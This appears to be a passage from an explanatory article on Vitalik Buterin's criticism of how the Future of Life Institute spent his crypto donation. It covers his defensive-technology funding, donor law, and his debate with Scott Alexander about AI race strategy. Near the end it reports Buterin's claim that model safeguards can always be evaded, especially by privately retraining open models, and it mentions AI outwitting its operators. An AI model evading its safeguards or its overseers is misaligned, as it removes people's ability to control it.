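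A ban on superintelligence would still need enforcers, probably inspectors with power over every large data centre in the world. Buterin's worry about concentrated power applies to them too, although he raised it about something else.

### Where Buterin and FLI agree

Buterin ended the post more warmly, calling the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI had announced nine days earlier, a "very good philosophical path forward". He liked that it united conservatives, progressives, libertarians and religious leaders in different countries. He also welcomed FLI's research on how to stop AI from concentrating power, wished the organisation well and asked it to be careful.

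The declaration was itself political organising by FLI, so Buterin's praise for it suggests that he does not oppose cultural and political action as such. He seems to object to campaigns for laws that would force other people to comply, and to mind much less when FLI tries to persuade them.

### The case for politics

Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, has defended a political approach by appealing to urgency. When world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence in September 2026, Aguirre welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but wrote that the situation "requires practical solutions". He was answering the politicians, but the same reasoning applies to Buterin. If companies could build an uncontrollable AI within a few years, protective inventions may arrive too late. Even if they arrive in time, a better air filter does nothing about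 a machine that can outwit the people who run it. Somebody has to make the companies stop, which in practice means governments.

Buterin's approach works best if the main danger is people misusing AI and there is time to prepare for them, while FLI's works best if it is the AI itself and there is little time. Both dangers could be real, so both sides could be partly right, but a charity with limited money has to decide which danger to prepare for first.

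### What Buterin funds instead

Buterin (2023) had already set out his alternative in *My techno-optimism*, written a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in praise of faster technological progress. Buterin agreed that technology could make the future far better, but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed. In his view, some inventions protect people from the harm that other inventions do, and companies that pursue only profit will make too few of these protective inventions. Jaan Tallinn, a member of FLI's board, gave Buterin comments on the essay, so he knew about this view more than two years before the post.

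Buterin calls the approach d/acc, short for defensive accelerationism. It means building protective technology quickly and publishing the designs so that no one can keep others from using them. According to MEXC, he recently set aside $40 million for this. That is 7% to 10% of what FLI's tokens probably sold for, and nearly as much as FLI spent in 2025.

A large part of the $40 million is for secure hardware, meaning computer chips that attackers cannot take over and governments cannot use for mass spying. Another part is for software that engineers can verify, for instance by proving mathematically that it lacks certain kinds of flaws. AI has become very good at finding such flaws, so verified software would protect hospitals and banks as well as cryptocurrency.

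The rest is for defence against pandemics. Good air filters remove airborne viruses from a room, including new ones. PCR, the method behind the most accurate Covid tests, copies tiny amounts of genetic material until there is enough to detect. Passive PCR testing would continuously sample a building's air or surfaces, so it could detect an outbreak before anyone felt ill enough to see a doctor.

These defences have an advantage over refusals because they don't require anyone to identify the attacker in advance or to trust a company or a regulator. But they take a long time to install. Landlords pay for the filters while tenants and visitors get most of the benefit, so many landlords will not buy them unless somebody campaigns successfully for a law that requires it in building codes.

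### Did FLI drop its earlier plan?

FLI does not appear to have published the roadmap it showed Buterin. The closest substitute is its July 2021 announcement of the $25 million grant programme, made weeks after the gift. The table compares the subjects in that announcement with what FLI is known to have done about them since.

| Subject in 2021 | What FLI has done since |
|---|---|
| AI | Fellowships, research grants, lobbying, open letters and advertising |
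| Nuclear war | Ten research awards, worth $3 million to $5 million |
| Engineered pandemics | Part of a $1.5 million study of how AI affects several risks |
| Autonomous weapons | A project that brings together people from the US, China and the EU |
| Media bias | $14.2 million for Improve the News from 2021 to 2024, including Lightcone's grants |

In late 2026 the Future of Life Institute still listed AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons as its focus areas. But all four recent projects on its website were about AI: the Pro-Human Assembly, an index that grades AI companies on safety, the declaration and the advertising campaign.

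FLI has therefore added to the plan more than it has abandoned it. Improve the News fits Buterin's description of "pro-epistemics", and it received more from 2021 to 2024 than FLI spent on marketing from 2023 to 2025. The nuclear research also went ahead, but its funding did not grow with the rest of the budget. The nuclear awards, at about $1.3 million a year, were equal to 13% of FLI's spending in 2023, excluding the transfer to Lightcone, and 3% in 2025. The clearest gap is in biology, the field Buterin used to illustrate his argument.

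FLI also had a history of political work. In 2017 it helped release *Slaughterbots*, a short film about killer drones, to build support for a ban on autonomous weapons. By the end of 2021 it was also lobbying on the EU's AI Act. Buterin is right that FLI's work has shifted a great deal toward politics, but he could have known in 2021 that it ran campaigns.

FLI also had a good reason to change the balance. OpenAI released ChatGPT 18 months after the gift, and AI has since advanced far faster than most people expected in 2021. A charity that works on the largest risks should move money toward a risk when it grows. Buterin mostly objects to FLI putting the money into advertising, which is a separate question.

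### Why Buterin cannot redirect the money

Under US law, a charity owns a gift once the donor has handed it over, so a donor who wants a say afterwards has to attach terms beforehand. A restriction limits what the charity may use the money for, while a condition is something the charity must do to receive or keep it. If Buterin had restricted his tokens to work on pandemics, FLI would have owned them at once but could have spent them only on pandemics. If he had made the gift conditional on FLI hiring ten biologists, he could have taken the tokens back had it not hired them.

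FLI describes the gift as "unconditional", and Buterin does not appear to have restricted it. FLI must still spend the money on its charitable purposes, but those are broad enough to cover both the ozone layer and a television advertisement. A charity that raises money for a stated purpose can sometimes have a duty to spend it on that purpose, even without a written agreement. Such a duty would hardly help Buterin, because the roadmap he describes covered every major existential risk, along with peace and truth, and it would be difficult to find anything FLI has done outside it.

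Even donors who write restrictions down have trouble enforcing them. In many states only the attorney general can sue, unless the donor has reserved that right. Charles and Marie Robertson gave $35 million in 1961 to train Princeton University's graduate students for careers in government. They put it in a supporting organisation, the same legal form as Lightcone, and their family held three of its seven board seats. Their children sued in 2002, arguing that Princeton had spent the money on other things. The two sides settled six years later, after spending tens of millions of dollars on legal fees, and Princeton kept most of the fund.

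FLI could not refund Buterin either, because a US charity may not give its assets away to a private person. CryptoRelief, which was not a US charity, sent him back $100 million in 2022. FLI could give money to other charities that work on air filters or secure chips, but Buterin can only try to persuade its directors, in private or on X, that this is the best use of it.

### Terms that would have given him more control

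Each of these terms would have cost FLI something. The figures assume that the tokens sold for between $420 million and $540 million.

| Term | Effect on FLI's direction | Cost to FLI |
|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds for AI, biology and nuclear war | FLI could not have shifted towards AI | $140 million to $180 million tied up in each field, whatever happened in the others |
| Ten yearly instalments | Buterin could have withheld half by March 2026 | No certainty that it could pay for long commitments |
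| Spending everything within ten years | None, but the money would run out by 2031 | $42 million to $54 million a year to give away, starting with four employees |
| A limit of $25 million, with the rest going elsewhere | FLI would have stayed small | At least $395 million |

Dividing the money into equal thirds would have preserved the roadmap but probably wasted a lot of it. FLI's ten nuclear awards totaled at most $5 million, and few fields that small could make good use of 30 times as much.

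Instalments would have given Buterin the most influence, but they work badly with a meme coin. At the 2026 price of $5.90 per million tokens, a tenth of FLI's tokens, about 4.56 trillion, would be worth about $27 million on paper, roughly half what FLI got for the same number in 2021. Buterin could have avoided this loss of value by selling all the tokens first and paying the instalments in dollars, but he did not believe anyone could sell them.

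If Buterin had given the money in instalments, FLI would also have had to keep its largest donor happy every year, and critics who suspected one rich man of steering AI policy would have had a much stronger case. Buterin would have shared responsibility for whatever he kept funding, which is what he wrote the post to deny.

A limit would have best addressed his mistake, which was misjudging how much the tokens would bring in. One sentence about what to do with anything above $25 million would have been enough. He could also have put the tokens in a donor-advised fund and recommended grants over time. But he expected the coins to collapse within days, so there seemed little point in negotiating over money that might never exist.

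### His reply to Scott Alexander

Buterin returned to the idea of a "good-guy" company in November 2026, in an argument with Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read among people who worry about AI. Alexander had criticised a strategy he called SURA, "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Under SURA, people who think their AI company is building something that could end the world should resign at once and tell the media and governments why.

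Alexander would most like a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, though he disagrees with Alexander about nearly everything else. Alexander also wants a fallback, which he calls Plan C. Buterin (2026) summarises it in four steps in *Contra Scott on SURA*. The companies that care most about safety race ahead of the others. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves. They then put all their effort into making one AI safe, and release it just before less careful companies catch up.

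Buterin counts Alexander among his five greatest heroes, but he uses Alexander's own earlier writing to argue against him. In the 2010s Alexander praised "asymmetric weapons", methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Logical debate is asymmetric because true claims are easier to support with good evidence, while violence works just as well for people who are wrong. Buterin thinks Plan C fails this test because any company that believes it is the good one can follow the plan, even if it is mistaken.

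According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he also doubts the plan's assumptions. The plan works only if people can align a superintelligent system and separate its safety from its abilities, and if the leading company keeps control under intense pressure. If several companies follow the plan, each will see the others' progress as a threat, and the race will speed up. The winners would also have to share the benefits. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports his argument that the companies' existing proposals focus on their own countries and give everyone else no enforceable claim.

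Alexander replied that he had never opposed a negotiated pause, only surrender by one side after negotiations fail. He would not argue that Ukraine should lay down its arms because war is evil, or that one country should scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the reply and answers it with other examples. In one, a drug cartel plans to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

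The two sets of comparisons differ on one point. Ukraine's army endangers its enemy, and a stockpile of bombs does no harm until somebody uses it. But if building a superintelligence could accidentally kill everyone, no matter who builds it, even a careful company's project endangers the whole world. Alexander's comparisons hold only if the careful company is enough safer than its rivals to justify the extra speed.

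Buterin and FLI hold similar views on this question. FLI penalises Buterin fellows who go to work for the leading companies. Buterin is milder, and treats public resignation as one option alongside leaving quietly or doing work purely for the benefit of society.

Buterin and the institute disagree more about what should replace the race. Buterin wants to spread defensive tools widely and sympathizes with the laboratories, in China and elsewhere, that release their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work. For the most powerful systems, he suggested a "transparent sandbox" in which several countries would each hold part of the weights. He had protected his own SHIB similarly, by splitting the key between two pieces of paper, but he needed that key only once. People would need all the parts of an AI model every time they used it, so any country could shut it down by refusing to take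 part.

Buterin claims only "medium confidence" in the essay, and he has most reason to doubt his view of open models. In March he argued that people can always find ways around a model's safeguards. Safeguards are easiest to get around in the open models he wants to keep available, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it in private. If such a model could help someone design a pandemic, the air filters would have to be in place before its release.
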